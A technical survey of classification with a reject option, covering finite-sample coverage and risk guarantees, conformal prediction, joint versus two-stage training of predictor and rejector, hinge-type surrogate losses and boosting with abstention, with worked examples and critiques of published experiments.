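Held-out data give a simpler guarantee that applies to any predictor, including a deep network. Suppose a hospital can refer up to 30% of patients and has 99 held-out cases. The designer estimates the conditional risk of each case and uses the 70th smallest estimate as the threshold. If a new patient comes from the same population and there are no ties, her estimate is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when it is added to the other 99. It therefore has exactly a 70% chance of falling at or below the threshold. For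 n held-out cases and a coverage target ω, the designer uses the k-th smallest estimate, where k is ω(n + 1) rounded up.

This needs no labels, and the estimates don't have to be accurate. Poor estimates raise the selective risk but leave coverage as it was.

The 70% coverage is an average over possible held-out samples. For nine samples out of ten, the coverage lies between about 62% and 77%. A hospital that wants at least 70% coverage with 95% probability should use the 78th smallest estimate, which rejects 22% of patients on average.

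### A threshold for a risk target

A risk target requires labels. Suppose the designer has fixed the predictor and the threshold in advance, and the model accepts n of the held-out cases and makes k errors on them. The upper limit u on the selective risk is the value at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = δ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, 59 accepted cases without an error are enough to bound the selective risk below 5% at 95% confidence. With one error, the same bound requires 93 accepted cases.

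In the example with easy, middling and hard patients, accepting the first two groups gives a true selective risk of 0.069. Certifying a limit of 0.10 from 300 accepted patients allows at most 21 errors, or 7%. The program meets the limit, but it would pass this test only about six times in ten. A larger sample would raise its chance of passing.

The designer usually searches for the threshold with the highest coverage, and the calculation must then account for the number of thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, sort the m held-out cases by confidence and repeatedly halve the range of thresholds, which takes log₂ m steps, rounded up. They divide δ equally among the steps. With 5,000 held-out cases there are 13 steps, and certifying a risk below 5% takes 109 accepted cases without an error, instead of the 59 needed for a single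 fixed threshold. Their proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although later thresholds depend on earlier results. A more cautious designer could fix 5,000 candidate thresholds in advance and divide δ among all of them, which is valid for any order of search but raises the requirement to 225 cases.

The method worked well on images. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its highest class score as the confidence measure. They set δ to 0.001, chose each threshold on about 5,000 images, and tested it on another 5,000.

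| Risk target | Selective risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the held-out sample. If the confidence score is poor, the error limit still holds, but coverage may be very low. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that only joint training could reach the best coverage, and presented a threshold on a trained network as a first step. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to programs that identify molecules from mass spectra.

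These coverage and risk guarantees both assume that the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient, the guarantees no longer hold.

### Conformal prediction

A two-class conformal predictor whose sets contain the true label with probability 1 − ε answers only when the set has exactly one label. It's tempting to read ε as the error rate of those answers, but *Classification with Reject Option* shows that the rate is

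(ε − P(empty set)) / P(one label)

An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so the rest of the allowed errors occur in sets with one label. At ε = 0.05, if half of the sets have one label and none are empty, the selective risk is 0.05/0.5 = 10%.

Both probabilities can be estimated without labels. If 1,000 new cases at ε = 0.05 produce 10 empty sets and 600 with one label, the estimated selective risk is (50 − 10)/600 = 6.7%. Not needing labels for this estimate is the main practical advantage over the binomial bound, which needs a label for every accepted held-out case. But the user chooses ε and then finds out the selective risk, so someone with a target risk can't set it directly. Some coverages may also be impossible to achieve. In one of the paper's experiments, at most about 40% of the sets had a single label at any ε.

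The formula is exact if the method breaks ties at random and adds each true label to the data before the next prediction. It gives the error probability averaged over possible data. With a fixed calibration sample, the overall error rate depends on that sample, so a bound that holds with high probability needs an extra margin to account for this. The data must again be exchangeable.

### A separate limit for each class

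*Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for separate limits on the two types of error. At most a share α₀ of healthy patients may get a wrong answer, and at most a share α₁ of sick patients. Rejected patients count toward the total in each group but not as errors. The method learns two regions, one meant to contain most healthy patients and the other most sick ones, makes their overlap as small as it can, and rejects the cases that fall in it.

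With high probability, the error in each class exceeds its limit by at most a term of order √(d ln nⱼ / nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of training cases in that class. If 50 of 1,000 training patients are sick, this term is about four times as large for missed disease as for false alarms, so the guarantee is weaker for missed disease, which is usually the more serious error.

Kalan and colleagues' method can remove the allowance by randomising. With some probability, it replaces a learned region with the set of all inputs, which can't exclude any patient of that class. If α₁ is 0.05 and the allowance is also 0.05, this happens half the time. The limit then holds with high probability over the training data, but only on average over the random choice. A hospital that makes the choice once and keeps the result could still end up with a rule that misses more than 5% of sick patients.

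They also prove that, in the worst case, the share of cases any method rejects differs from the best possible share by at least a term of order √(d/n). This term arises from learning the whole rule from a class with VC dimension d. The binomial bound for a fixed predictor doesn't depend on d, because the held-out data are used only to choose one threshold. With few labelled cases, it is therefore much easier to certify a threshold on a finished predictor. However, even the best threshold is limited by the quality of the confidence score it applies to, whereas a method that learns the regions together is measured against the best pair in the class.

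## When training the two parts together makes a difference

The case for joint training combines three claims: the rejector needs its own function class, the designer should choose the predictor with rejection in mind, and one optimisation should fit both parts. Papers often argue for all three together, but each can hold without the others.

### A function class for the rejector

Confidence-based rejection derives the rejector from the predictor h instead of choosing it from a separate set of functions. With two classes, h is typically real-valued and predicts the positive class when h(x) > 0, and the model rejects x when |h(x)| is at most some threshold γ. Cortes and colleagues point out that this restriction does no harm if h(x) is the true probability of the positive class minus one half, because |h(x)| then falls exactly as the conditional risk rises. However, a linear h rarely has this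 form.

The counterexample has a single input variable. The best linear predictor is h(x) = x − θ, but the cases to reject are all those below a point η, which is less than θ. Rejecting cases where |h(x)| ≤ γ removes an interval centred on θ. An interval wide enough to include any cases below η also includes everything between η and θ, and a stretch at least as long above θ.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 10. Below 2 the two classes are equally likely, from 2 to 5 every case is negative, and above 5 every case is positive. The predictor h(x) = x − 5 then misclassifies 10% of all cases, all of them below 2. At c = 0.2, the linear rejector r(x) = x − 2 rejects exactly the cases below 2, for a rejection loss of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A threshold on |x − 5| first rejects cases near 5, which h classifies correctly. Its lowest possible loss is 0.10, when it rejects nothing.

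Joint training doesn't repair this, since even moving the predictor's boundary and the width of the interval together gives nothing below 0.10. Two-stage training does find the optimal pair if the rejector can be any linear function. Ordinary fitting puts the predictor's boundary at 5, and fitting the rejector afterwards puts its boundary at 2. The counterexample is therefore a reason to give the rejector its own function class, but not a reason to train the two parts together.

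Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, cite the result as showing that confidence-based rejection is suboptimal when the predictor differs from the Bayes-optimal one. Here the predictor differs only in its score, since x − 5 gives a most probable class at every x but its size doesn't track the conditional risk. Fitting the class probabilities better usually improves the score too. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats errors in approximating the probabilities and errors in ranking the cases as separate terms, but notes that reducing the first tends to reduce the second when the score is the highest class probability.

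### A predictor chosen with rejection in mind

A predictor from a limited class can't be right on every case, so fitting it means accepting errors on some cases to get others right. Ordinary training counts all errors equally, including those on cases the model will reject. The predictor may therefore use its limited capacity to fit cases where its answer will never be used.

Suppose the input takes four values:

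| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the positive class | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |

The predictor may only say "positive above a threshold". Without rejection, the best threshold lies between 3 and 4. It errs on 90% of cases at input 2 and 30% at input 3, so its error rate is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.33. A threshold between 1 and 2 errs on 10% at input 2 and 70% at input 3, which gives 0.02 + 0.35 = 0.37. Now add a rejector that can reject any set of inputs, at c = 0.2:

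| Predictor | Error without rejection | Rejected inputs | Coverage | Rejection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold between 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Threshold between 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Unrestricted | 0.17 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The threshold between 3 and 4 sacrifices accuracy on input 2 to gain accuracy on input 3, which the model then rejects anyway. The jointly best threshold is between 1 and 2. Its selective risk is higher, 0.04 instead of zero, because the model now answers at input 2 and is wrong there 10% of the time. Answering those cases still gives a lower average loss than rejecting them at 0.2 each.

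The gain depends on c. Up to c = 0.1 both predictors do equally well, since rejecting inputs 2 and 3 is optimal for either. The gain from the jointly best threshold then grows to 0.04 at c = 0.3. After that it shrinks, reaching zero at about c = 0.43, because answering at input 3 becomes worthwhile and the threshold between 3 and 4 is better for that input. If the rejector can reject everything, the gain is at most c.

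The example also needs noisy labels. If x determines the label, the conditional risk of any predictor is either 0 or 1 at each input. An unrestricted rejector can then reject exactly the errors, so the rejection loss is c times the error rate. The most accurate predictor is therefore also the best one for rejection, however limited the predictor class.

### The 35-point figure

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, made the capacity argument for the case where a person either accepts a model's recommendation or solves the task alone. In their main experiments, a correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Solving the task alone always gave the right answer but deducted half a point. The person therefore accepts when the model's confidence is at least 0.75, which corresponds to c = 0.25. Their figure compares two predictors that each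 separate the classes with a straight line. The less accurate one gets an extra cluster of cases wrong, but it gets another cluster right and places it far enough from the line that the person no longer has to solve those cases alone.

*When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) redraws the figure with 35 points and assumes that a person answers every rejected case correctly. The most accurate line gets 24 points right by itself, and it has to reject 20 for the line and the person together to get 34 right. A line fitted to take rejection into account gets only 21 right by itself but reaches the same total with 15 rejections.

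These counts depend on the rejector as well as the lines. The more accurate line makes 11 errors. With 34 correct answers accepted, one error can be accepted too, so 10 of the line's 20 rejections are errors and the other 10 are correct predictions. The other line makes 14 errors, and only 2 of its 15 rejections are correct predictions. A rejector that could pick out the errors exactly would need 10 rejections for the first line and 13 for the second, so the more accurate line would be better. The less accurate line does better here because the rejector can reject errors only along with correct predictions around them.

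In a third panel, Li and colleagues fitted a support vector machine with a curved boundary to the same points, without taking rejection into account. They argue that the paradox came from the straight line. A linear predictor has to sacrifice accuracy in one region to do well in another, but a sufficiently flexible one doesn't.

### Weak realizability

This reply depends on weak realizability, which holds when the predictor's function class contains the Bayes-optimal predictor. The class need not contain all functions, and the predictor may still make many errors where the labels are noisy.

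Under this condition, the Bayes-optimal predictor minimises the rejection loss for every fixed rejector, because it has the lowest possible conditional risk wherever r accepts, and predictions don't matter where r rejects. The designer can fit h on all the data as if there were no reject option and learn r afterwards. Li and colleagues call this "no-rejection learning". They conclude that classification needs special losses for joint training only when the class lacks the Bayes-optimal predictor. (Their main subject is regression, where they also bound the loss when the condition fails.)

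Joint training makes better use of a limited class of predictors, but a richer class can remove the limitation. In the four-input example, the Bayes-optimal prediction is positive at inputs 2 and 4 and negative at 1 and 3. No single threshold does this, so weak realizability fails for the threshold class, and ordinary fitting gives a loss of 0.14. If the class includes the Bayes-optimal predictor, ordinary fitting finds it and the loss falls to 0.12. The jointly best threshold also reaches 0.12, because it agrees with the Bayes-optimal predictor at the three inputs that the model accepts. At higher rejection costs, its loss is higher than the Bayes-optimal predictor's. At c = 0.4, the best pair also accepts input 3, and the loss is 0.17 with the Bayes-optimal predictor, 0.22 with the jointly best threshold and 0.23 with the threshold fitted first.

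The argument holds r fixed while h changes, which isn't possible if r is a threshold on the confidence of h. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues show the consequence. On synthetic data modelled on their figure, a small neural network trained in the ordinary way was 100% accurate, so weak realizability was no obstacle. Yet the team's average payoff was 0.854 out of 1, which means the person was checking about 29% of the answers even though they were right. Training on the team's expected payoff lowered accuracy to 90% but raised the average payoff to 0.911. A separate rejector could have accepted every answer from the original network and scored 1. The network already had enough capacity, and the gain came from changing its confidence scores.

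Capacity did limit linear predictors on the same synthetic data, which was built to show this effect. Training them on the team's payoff lowered accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, covering credit, recidivism and hospital mortality, it lowered the average payoff for both linear predictors and networks. This was partly because the training objective used the model's own probabilities to compute expected payoff. Bansal and colleagues therefore cut each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear predictor with the highest actual payoff. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the payoff on test data by 0.068 for the synthetic data, but the change was only between −0.016 and 0.007 for the real datasets. They attribute the losses to overfitting.

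### How large the gap can be

The best theory on the size of the gap comes from deferral, where the model passes rejected cases to an expert whose mistakes count toward the loss. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of deferral, calls two-stage training "staged learning" and describes it as suboptimal compared with joint training.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves how the worst-case gap between two-stage and joint training depends on the function classes. Let d be the VC dimension of the predictor's class and d_R that of the rejector's class. For any two classes, there is a distribution and an expert for which the error is at least 1/(d + 1) higher after two-stage training than after joint training. There are also classes with these dimensions for which the gap never exceeds d_R/d. With d = 50 and d_R = 5, the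 two bounds are about 0.02 and 0.10. The lower bound is compatible with weak realizability, which depends on the distribution as well as the class, because the Bayes-optimal predictor lies outside the class in the worst case. The lower bound also allows the expert's error rate to vary between cases, so it doesn't carry over directly to a fixed cost c.

Using the CIFAR-10 photographs, Charusaie and colleagues simulated an expert who was always right on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the predictor's network and kept the rejector's size fixed.

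Two-stage training did better when few cases came with an expert's prediction, because its predictor could learn from all the labelled data, while joint training used only the cases that the expert had also judged. With a fixed rejection cost, nobody has to collect expert predictions, so this advantage disappears. Two-stage training keeps a related advantage because, as Li and colleagues observe, directly minimising the rejection loss fits the predictor only to the cases that the current rejector accepts. In the four-input example, the best pair accepts half of the data, so the predictor would be fitted only to that half.

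### One optimisation for both

When the predictor's class is limited, alternating between the two parts (fitting h, choosing the best r for it, refitting h on the accepted cases, and so on) can fail to find the jointly best pair. In the four-input example, this process can stop at once. With the threshold between 3 and 4, the rejector removes inputs 2 and 3. Every threshold between 1 and 4 makes no errors on the remaining cases, so refitting h need not move the threshold. Changing either part alone cannot reduce the loss below 0.14, but moving the threshold and accepting input 2 together reduces it to 0.12. Li and colleagues prove that alternating can get stuck in the same way in regression.

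Training with a single joint objective doesn't guarantee success either. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear predictor paired with a linear rejector that defers to an expert. Even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with an error clearly below one half, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Without deferral, a linear program can efficiently find a linear predictor that makes no errors, if one exists.

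The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". The system then outputs "positive" only where the predictor does and the rejector accepts. This region is the intersection of two half-spaces, and earlier work had shown that such intersections are hard to learn. Because this expert's errors depend on the case, the proof doesn't directly cover a fixed c.

Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. Solving it exactly gives the predictor and rejection rule that together have the lowest training error, but this is practical only for datasets of moderate size. On synthetic data with 1,000 training cases, where the best possible test error was 7.5%, the exact search reached 11.2%. Their new surrogate loss reached 17.8%, and the best of six earlier methods reached 21.4%. That earlier method also trained both parts together, so most of its excess error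 came from how it searched for the pair. On each real dataset, the new surrogate performed about as well as the best earlier method.

Mao and colleagues note that training a predictor can take hours or days, so retraining it together with a rejector may be impractical. The designer can still give the rejector its own function class and fit the rejector to the finished predictor.

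## Joint training for two classes

Exact search for the best predictor and rejector is practical only on datasets of moderate size, so most joint methods minimise a convex surrogate loss. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so standard solvers can find it. If the labels y are −1 and +1, the product y·h(x) is positive when the predictor h classifies x correctly.

### The double hinge loss

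Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, used confidence-based rejection, with a threshold γ on |h(x)|. Training minimises the average of a loss φ(z), where z = y·h(x):

- φ(z) = 1 − z·(1 − c)/c if z < 0
- φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

Later papers call this the double hinge loss. At c = 1/2 it is the ordinary hinge loss of support vector machines. At c = 0.25 it is three times as steep for wrong predictions as for weak correct ones.

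To see why these slopes work, let η be the probability of the positive class at some x. The expected loss at x is piecewise linear in h(x), with corners at −1, 0 and 1, and its minimum is at one of these corners, where its values are η/c, 1 and (1 − η)/c. Multiplying these values by c gives η, c and 1 − η, the expected losses from predicting "negative", rejecting and predicting "positive". Minimising the expected double hinge loss over all functions therefore reproduces Chow's rule.

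The ideal h takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 leads to the same decisions. A function fitted to limited data also takes values in between, so the threshold matters. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that at γ = 1/2 the excess rejection loss (the amount above the lowest possible) is at most 2c times the excess surrogate loss. They also show that training needs fewer cases if η is rarely close to c or 1 − c. For a finite set of candidate functions, the estimation error can then shrink as fast as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

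*Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) derives a double hinge loss. Chow's rule changes its decision only at η = c and η = 1 − c, so the loss concentrates training on estimating probabilities near those two values.

Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, point out two practical drawbacks of Bartlett and Wegkamp's method. Its results depend heavily on the choice of γ, and the designer has to retrain h whenever c changes, because c is part of the loss. Like any confidence threshold, the method can reject only cases near the predictor's boundary.

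### One convex loss for two functions

Cortes and colleagues removed that restriction by training h and r as separate functions. They replaced the rejection loss with a convex function that is never below it, in four steps:

1. A case is either accepted or rejected, so at most one part of the rejection loss is above zero. The loss therefore equals the larger part: max(1{y·h(x) ≤ 0 and r(x) > 0}, c·1{r(x) ≤ 0}).
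2. For an accepted error, neither y·h(x) nor −r(x) is positive, so their average isn't either. The first part is therefore at most 1{(y·h(x) − r(x))/2 ≤ 0}.
3. Multiplying the average by a positive number α, and r(x) by a positive number β, leaves their signs unchanged.
4. The hinge function max(1 − u, 0) is never below 1{u ≤ 0}, so it can replace both indicators.

The result is the max-hinge loss:

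max( 1 + (α/2)(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − β·r(x)), 0 )

The max-hinge loss is convex because it is the maximum of expressions that are linear in h(x) and r(x). Step 2 uses the average of y·h(x) and −r(x) because their maximum would not give a convex loss. The plus-hinge loss adds the two hinge terms instead of taking the larger one, so it is never below the max-hinge loss.

### Why the constants matter

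With α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − 2c), the functions that minimise the expected max-hinge loss have the same signs as the Bayes-optimal pair. Cortes and colleagues prove this by minimising the loss at a single x, where it is again made of flat pieces with a few corners. At c = 0.25, β is 2 and the relevant corners are:

| Decision at x | h(x) | r(x) | Expected max-hinge loss | Expected rejection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
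| Predict positive | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5(1 − η) | 1 − η |
| Predict negative | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5η | η |
| Reject | 0 | −0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

For example, take h(x) = 2.5 and r(x) = 0.5. If y = +1, the max-hinge terms are 1 + (0.5 − 2.5)/2 = 0 and 0.25(1 − 1) = 0, so the loss is 0. If y = −1, the first term is 1 + (0.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2.5 and the second is still 0, so the loss is 2.5. If instead h(x) = 0 and r(x) = −0.75, the point is rejected and both terms equal 0.625 for either label.

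Each surrogate value is 2.5 times the corresponding rejection loss, so the same decision minimises both. At η = 0.9 the surrogate values for predicting "positive", predicting "negative" and rejecting are 0.25, 2.25 and 0.625, so the best decision is to predict "positive". At η = 0.6 they are 1, 1.5 and 0.625, so it is best to reject. For other rejection costs c, the multiplier is 3 − 2c.

A different β would train the model for the wrong cost. With α = 1, the corners show that the minimiser rejects when the less likely class has a probability above cβ/(1 + 2cβ). Setting this threshold equal to c gives β = 1/(1 − 2c). At c = 0.25, β = 1 would lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.167, and the model would reject too often. Only the ratio of β to α matters, since rescaling h and r together has the same effect as changing α.

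Cortes and colleagues prove calibration only for the max-hinge loss, and the plus-hinge loss needs a different constant. When α = 1, the three corners of the plus-hinge loss have values (2 + 1/β)(1 − η), (2 + 1/β)η and c(1 + 2β), which puts the threshold at cβ. The correct choice is therefore β = 1, which makes the threshold c. With β = 2 and c = 0.25, the threshold would be one half, and rejecting would never be better than predicting.

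### Guarantees, and costs near one half

A trained pair only comes close to the minimum, so the designer also needs to know how much a small excess in surrogate loss can matter. Cortes and colleagues prove that

excess rejection loss ≤ excess max-hinge loss / ((1 − c)(1 − 2c))

where both excesses are relative to the best unrestricted functions. The factor is 2.7 at c = 0.25, 8.3 at c = 0.4 and 18 at c = 0.45, and it grows without limit as c approaches one half.

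This growth comes from the proof, not the loss. Comparing the excess rejection loss with the excess max-hinge loss for each kind of wrong decision gives a factor of 1/(1 − c), which stays below 2. The worst case is a model that accepts x and predicts "positive" when the positive class has probability c. Its rejection loss is then 1 − 2c above the minimum, and its max-hinge loss is at least (1 − c)(1 − 2c) above its own minimum.

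Costs near one half also weaken the guarantee for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − δ over m training cases, every pair in the chosen function classes satisfies

L(h, r) ≤ average max-hinge loss on the training cases + α·Rad(H) + (2βc + α)·Rad(R) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

H is the class of predictors and R is the class of rejectors. Rad denotes Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match random labels. With the calibrated constants, the factor in front of Rad(R) is 1/(1 − 2c), which is 2 at c = 0.25 and 10 at c = 0.45. As c approaches one half, the ideal values of r get closer to zero, so small estimation errors can more easily change the sign of r.

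For kernel methods, which fit linear functions of transformed inputs, Rad is at most Λ/√m if the functions have norm at most Λ and the transformed inputs have length at most 1. The scores of 2.5 and −0.75 in the table require norms of at least 2.5 for h and 0.75 for r. With these minimum norms, c = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the last three terms add up to about 0.05 for 10,000 training cases. For 220 cases they add up to 0.35, which is more than the loss from rejecting everything, so the bound isn't useful for such a small dataset.

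### What a limited predictor does to the surrogate

The argument for joint training was that a limited predictor could ignore cases the model will reject. The max-hinge loss doesn't fully allow this. Suppose c = 0.25 and h(x) is 2.5 for a case whose label is −1. The lowest possible loss for this case is 1.25, at r(x) = −2, which is a clear rejection. With h(x) = 0, the loss could be as low as 0.625. The wrong score therefore raises the loss even though the prediction won't be used. This comes from step 2 of the derivation, where a strongly wrong score can outweigh a negative r(x) in the average.

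The effect can cancel the benefit of joint training. Take the earlier example with four inputs, where the best threshold predictor and rejector together had a rejection loss of 0.12 at c = 0.2, and fitting the predictor first gave 0.14. Let h be linear in the input and r unrestricted, and minimise the expected max-hinge loss exactly. The solution is:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
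| Probability of the positive class | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| h(x) | −2.6 | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| r(x) | 0.6 | −1.74 | −0.96 | −0.18 |

The model accepts only input 1, so coverage is 0.15 and the rejection loss is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. It rejects input 4 even though every case there is positive and h predicts "positive". A steeper line would raise the score at input 4 enough for the model to accept it, but it would also make the score at input 2 more wrong, which would increase the surrogate loss even though the model rejects input 2. Refitting only the rejector by Chow's rule would lower the rejection loss to 0.14, the same as two-stage training.

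This doesn't contradict the calibration result, which assumes unrestricted functions. Cortes and colleagues also give a guarantee for limited classes, but it covers only data on which some pair of predictor and rejection rule makes no errors and never rejects, so a reject option is of little use there.

Other researchers have criticised the shape of these losses. *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (2013) notes that the double hinge loss keeps rising inside the rejection region, where the true loss is constant at c, and that convex losses are sensitive to outliers and wrong labels. At c = 0.25, a case with y·h(x) = −2 has a double hinge loss of 7, whereas its true loss is at most 1. The paper's double ramp loss is bounded and closer to the true loss, but it isn't convex, so training minimises a difference of two convex functions. *Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive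 Linear Programming* (2018) points out that the joint loss of Cortes and colleagues isn't constant in the rejection region either.

A newer hinge loss does not penalize a predictor for cases it won't handle. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) train several classifiers that need different amounts of computation, together with a router that chooses one of them for each case. They multiply each classifier's hinge loss by the router's probability of choosing it, so a classifier with probability zero adds nothing to the loss. However, a product of two trained quantities is generally not convex in both. For a router that chooses in one step among T classifiers and K classes, they prove that the excess true loss is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss. This guarantee also compares the result with unrestricted functions.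 They note that a router can need more labelled data than the classifiers, and they use unlabelled cases to correct the router after training.

### The kernel algorithm and its experiment

To train the pair on m cases, Cortes and colleagues write h(x) = w·Φ(x) + b and r(x) = u·Φ′(x) + b′, where Φ and Φ′ are the input transformations given by two kernels. They then minimise

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (λ′/2)‖u‖² + Σᵢ ξᵢ

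subject to three conditions for every training case:

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 + (α/2)(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ·h(xᵢ))
- ξᵢ ≥ c(1 − β·r(xᵢ))
- ξᵢ ≥ 0

At the solution, ξᵢ equals the max-hinge loss on case i. The first two terms of the objective keep the functions small, and λ and λ′ set how strongly. The objective is quadratic and the conditions are linear, so this is a standard quadratic programme. The two kernels can differ. For example, a second-degree polynomial kernel for r allows an elliptical rejection region. If h is linear, the same kernel can also express confidence-based rejection, because |h(x)| ≤ γ is equivalent to h(x)² − γ² ≤ 0.

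The experiment compared this method with the double hinge loss on seven small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. Cortes and colleagues split each dataset at random into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1, and did this five times. They chose all settings by the rejection loss on the validation set. These are the average test results at c = 0.25, where "joint" means the max-hinge method:

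| Dataset | Loss, double hinge | Loss, joint | Rejected, double hinge | Rejected, joint | Errors, double hinge | Errors, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.024 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.135 | 0.030 |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.875 | 0.439 | 0.043 | 0.102 |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.055 | 0.700 | 0.227 | 0.043 |
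| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.172 | 0.081 | 0.068 |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.397 | 0.980 | 0.136 | 0.003 |

The published table describes the errors as errors on the non-rejected points, but most rows match the reported loss only if the errors are a share of all cases. For the double hinge on cod, 0.130 + 0.25 × 0.186 gives the reported loss of 0.176. The selective risk is therefore higher than the listed error. On liver, the joint method's error of 0.003 comes from the 2% of cases it accepted, so its selective risk is about 15%.

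The figures reported for joint training on pima are inconsistent. Rejecting 70% of cases alone adds 0.175 to the loss, which is more than the reported total of 0.171. If the rejection and error figures are right, the loss is 0.218, which is still below the double hinge's 0.241 but by a much smaller margin than reported.

A model that rejects everything has a loss of 0.25. On haberman the double hinge did worse than that, and on pima and liver it did only slightly better. The joint method's loss of 0.248 on liver is practically the same. Its clear successes were on cod, skin and banknote, where it lowered the loss by at least 40% and rejected fewer cases. Cortes and colleagues report significance at the 1% level for every dataset except liver and australian, using a paired t-test. But the five splits reuse the same cases, so they aren't independent and the test probably overstates the certainty.

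On cod and skin, much of the gain must come from a better predictor. If the joint model had accepted every case on cod, its errors would have risen to at most 0.092 + 0.024 = 0.116. The double hinge's errors were 0.130 even after it rejected 18.6% of cases. On skin, the joint model's errors would have risen to at most 0.082, while the double hinge's were 0.135.

Cortes and colleagues also moved the double hinge's threshold until it rejected as many cases as the joint method. Its error was then 0.186 on cod, compared with 0.092 for the joint method, and 0.135 on skin, compared with 0.030. The figure they give for australian, 0.349, looks like a mistake, because the double hinge already had errors on only 8.1% of all cases there, and rejecting a few more can't add errors.

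The joint method's predictor may be better partly because of tuning. Cortes and colleagues tried 11 values each for λ and λ′, or 121 combinations for each choice of kernels, while for the double hinge they list only kernels and 12 thresholds. The joint method also differs in both its training procedure and its use of a separate function class for r. The experiment didn't include a two-stage method with the same class for r, which would have separated these two effects.

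### Boosting with abstention

Kernel methods become slow on large datasets. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*, a second paper from 2016, applied the joint approach to boosting, which builds a strong model as a weighted sum of many simple rules. They used exponentials in place of the hinges:

exp(a(r(x) − y·h(x))) + c·exp(−b·r(x))

Minimising this over all functions gives the Bayes-optimal decisions exactly when b/a = 2√((1 − c)/c), which is about 3.46 at c = 0.25. The minimiser then accepts x when η(1 − η) is below c(1 − c), which is Chow's rule in another form. Ni and colleagues recover this condition as a special case and show in the same paper that direct extensions to more classes fail.

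Each simple rule is a pair (hₜ, rₜ), and both sums use the same weights. A typical pair, which Cortes and colleagues call an abstention stump, has two thresholds on one feature. It predicts "negative" below the lower threshold and "positive" above the upper one, and rejects in between. Every training case has two weights, one for the prediction term of the loss and one for the rejection term. The first is high when the current model is wrong or accepts with too little margin, and the second is high when the model rejects the case. In each round, the algorithm picks the pair with the best balance between weighted errors and weighted rejections, then adjusts that pair's weight in the sums. If the cases are sorted by the feature, it can usually find the best stump in time proportional to their number. The objective is convex, and the algorithm converges to its minimum.

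This paper does include a two-step method. It trains AdaBoost, a standard boosting algorithm, and then chooses a confidence threshold on validation data. The average test losses at c = 0.25 were:

| Dataset | Two-step boosting | Double hinge | Joint boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.083 | 0.204 | 0.068 |
| skin | 0.067 | 0.158 | 0.043 |
| banknote | 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| haberman | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
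| pima | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.190 |
| australian | 0.209 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Joint boosting had a lower loss than the two-step method on five of the six datasets. But the two-step method rejected every case in haberman, 89% in pima and 79% in australian. On australian it still rejected 80% at c = 0.45, with a loss of 0.365, while the double hinge rejected almost nothing and had a loss of 0.150. The smallest threshold available was 0.08, which was probably too high for AdaBoost's scores on these data. A finer set of thresholds might have removed much of the gap.

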